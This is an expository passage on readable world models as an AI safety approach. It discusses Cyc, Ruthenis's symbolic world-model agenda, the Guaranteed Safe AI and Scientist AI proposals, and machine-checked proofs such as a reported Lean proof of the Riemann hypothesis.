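These judgments are compatible, because Liu is mainly asking whether Cyc became intelligent, while Cyc's defenders are mainly praising how it represented knowledge. Cyc is good evidence that people can trace individual answers in a store of tens of millions of labeled statements. But it never came close to a person's general competence, so it isn't evidence that a store large enough for that would be equally traceable. Nobody has published an experiment in which outsiders tried to find Cyc's false beliefs or predict its answers.

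### Proposals for large readable world models

Cyc's staff wrote its knowledge by hand, whereas *Research Agenda* (Ruthenis, 2025) proposes an automated process that would take in a large amount of data and produce a world model in a symbolic language such as Python. The process could use neural networks, as long as its output was symbolic. Thane Ruthenis, an independent AI safety researcher, thinks earlier symbolic systems failed because it is hard to find the right symbolic model through repeated adjustments to a symbolic model. Ruthenis compares reading the finished world model to understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook.

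Ruthenis argues that an advanced world model need not be a mess, since people can understand their own world models. They divide things into parts, such as a body into organs and organs into cells, and think about one level at a time. The shortest description of the world should have a similar structure, because it would state each shared pattern only once. Measuring length in Python should also make the process less likely to produce a program with a neural network hidden in it, since the program would have to write out every weight.

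Wyeth also starts from compression but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Both could be partly right. The shortest program might be well organized but very hard to read, because it would leave out descriptive names, comments and repeated explanations to save space. Ruthenis expects some of this difficulty and thinks practical adjustments could reduce it. The appeal to human minds is also weaker than it seems, because people can describe many of their beliefs but usually can't say how they recognize a face. Ruthenis concedes in a footnote that some parts of a person's world model may be accessible only through intuition.

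The plan has three unsolved parts, which were at different stages in September 2025:

- Learning a higher-level concept from many examples of its parts, such as a cell from its molecules. Ruthenis considered the theory well developed.
- Recognizing the same concept when it appears in different data, as when a newspaper's front page describes different events each day. Ruthenis had an informal understanding of this but no finished mathematics.
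- Sorting raw data into suitable sets of examples automatically. In *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3*, Ruthenis reported having done little work on this.

Ruthenis optimistically estimated that the whole project would take three to five years, and Ruthenis's forum profile asks for more funding. One commenter who works on program induction, which tries to learn programs from examples, thought the plan would require a revolution in that field and could not see what new method would bring it about. Another argued that there are endless facts to learn about anything, even wrinkled shirts, so a learner needs goals to decide what is worth knowing. Ruthenis replied that people could decide by choosing the data. That would work for a model of a single subject but is less convincing for a general one.

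Two better-known proposals also depend on large world models. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes systems with a world model, a formal definition of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the AI's actions meet that definition according to the model. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals. One part would generate theories to explain what it observes, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with an explicit estimate of uncertainty.

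Both papers set out plans, not working systems with a person's breadth of knowledge. Byrnes's objection to the first approach is that nobody can prove what an AI will do in the real world, because no formal system contains the real world. Supporters of the approach can answer that engineers routinely rely on imperfect models. Someone would still have to find the model's errors, though, and the size argument applies to that work too.

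### Checking without reading

People can sometimes check something that is too long to read. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. It was 17 million lines long, and reading it at one line per second would take more than six months without sleep. But it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it as correct the next day.

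A person still had to confirm that the theorem at the end of the proof was the Riemann hypothesis and that the checking program was sound, but both are tiny compared with the proof. The same approach could help an observer find out whether a large world model ever leads an agent to choose a certain action, since the requirement might be only one line long. It would not show whether the model is true. A computer can check that a conclusion follows from the statement "tires are usually black", but checking the statement itself requires looking at tires.
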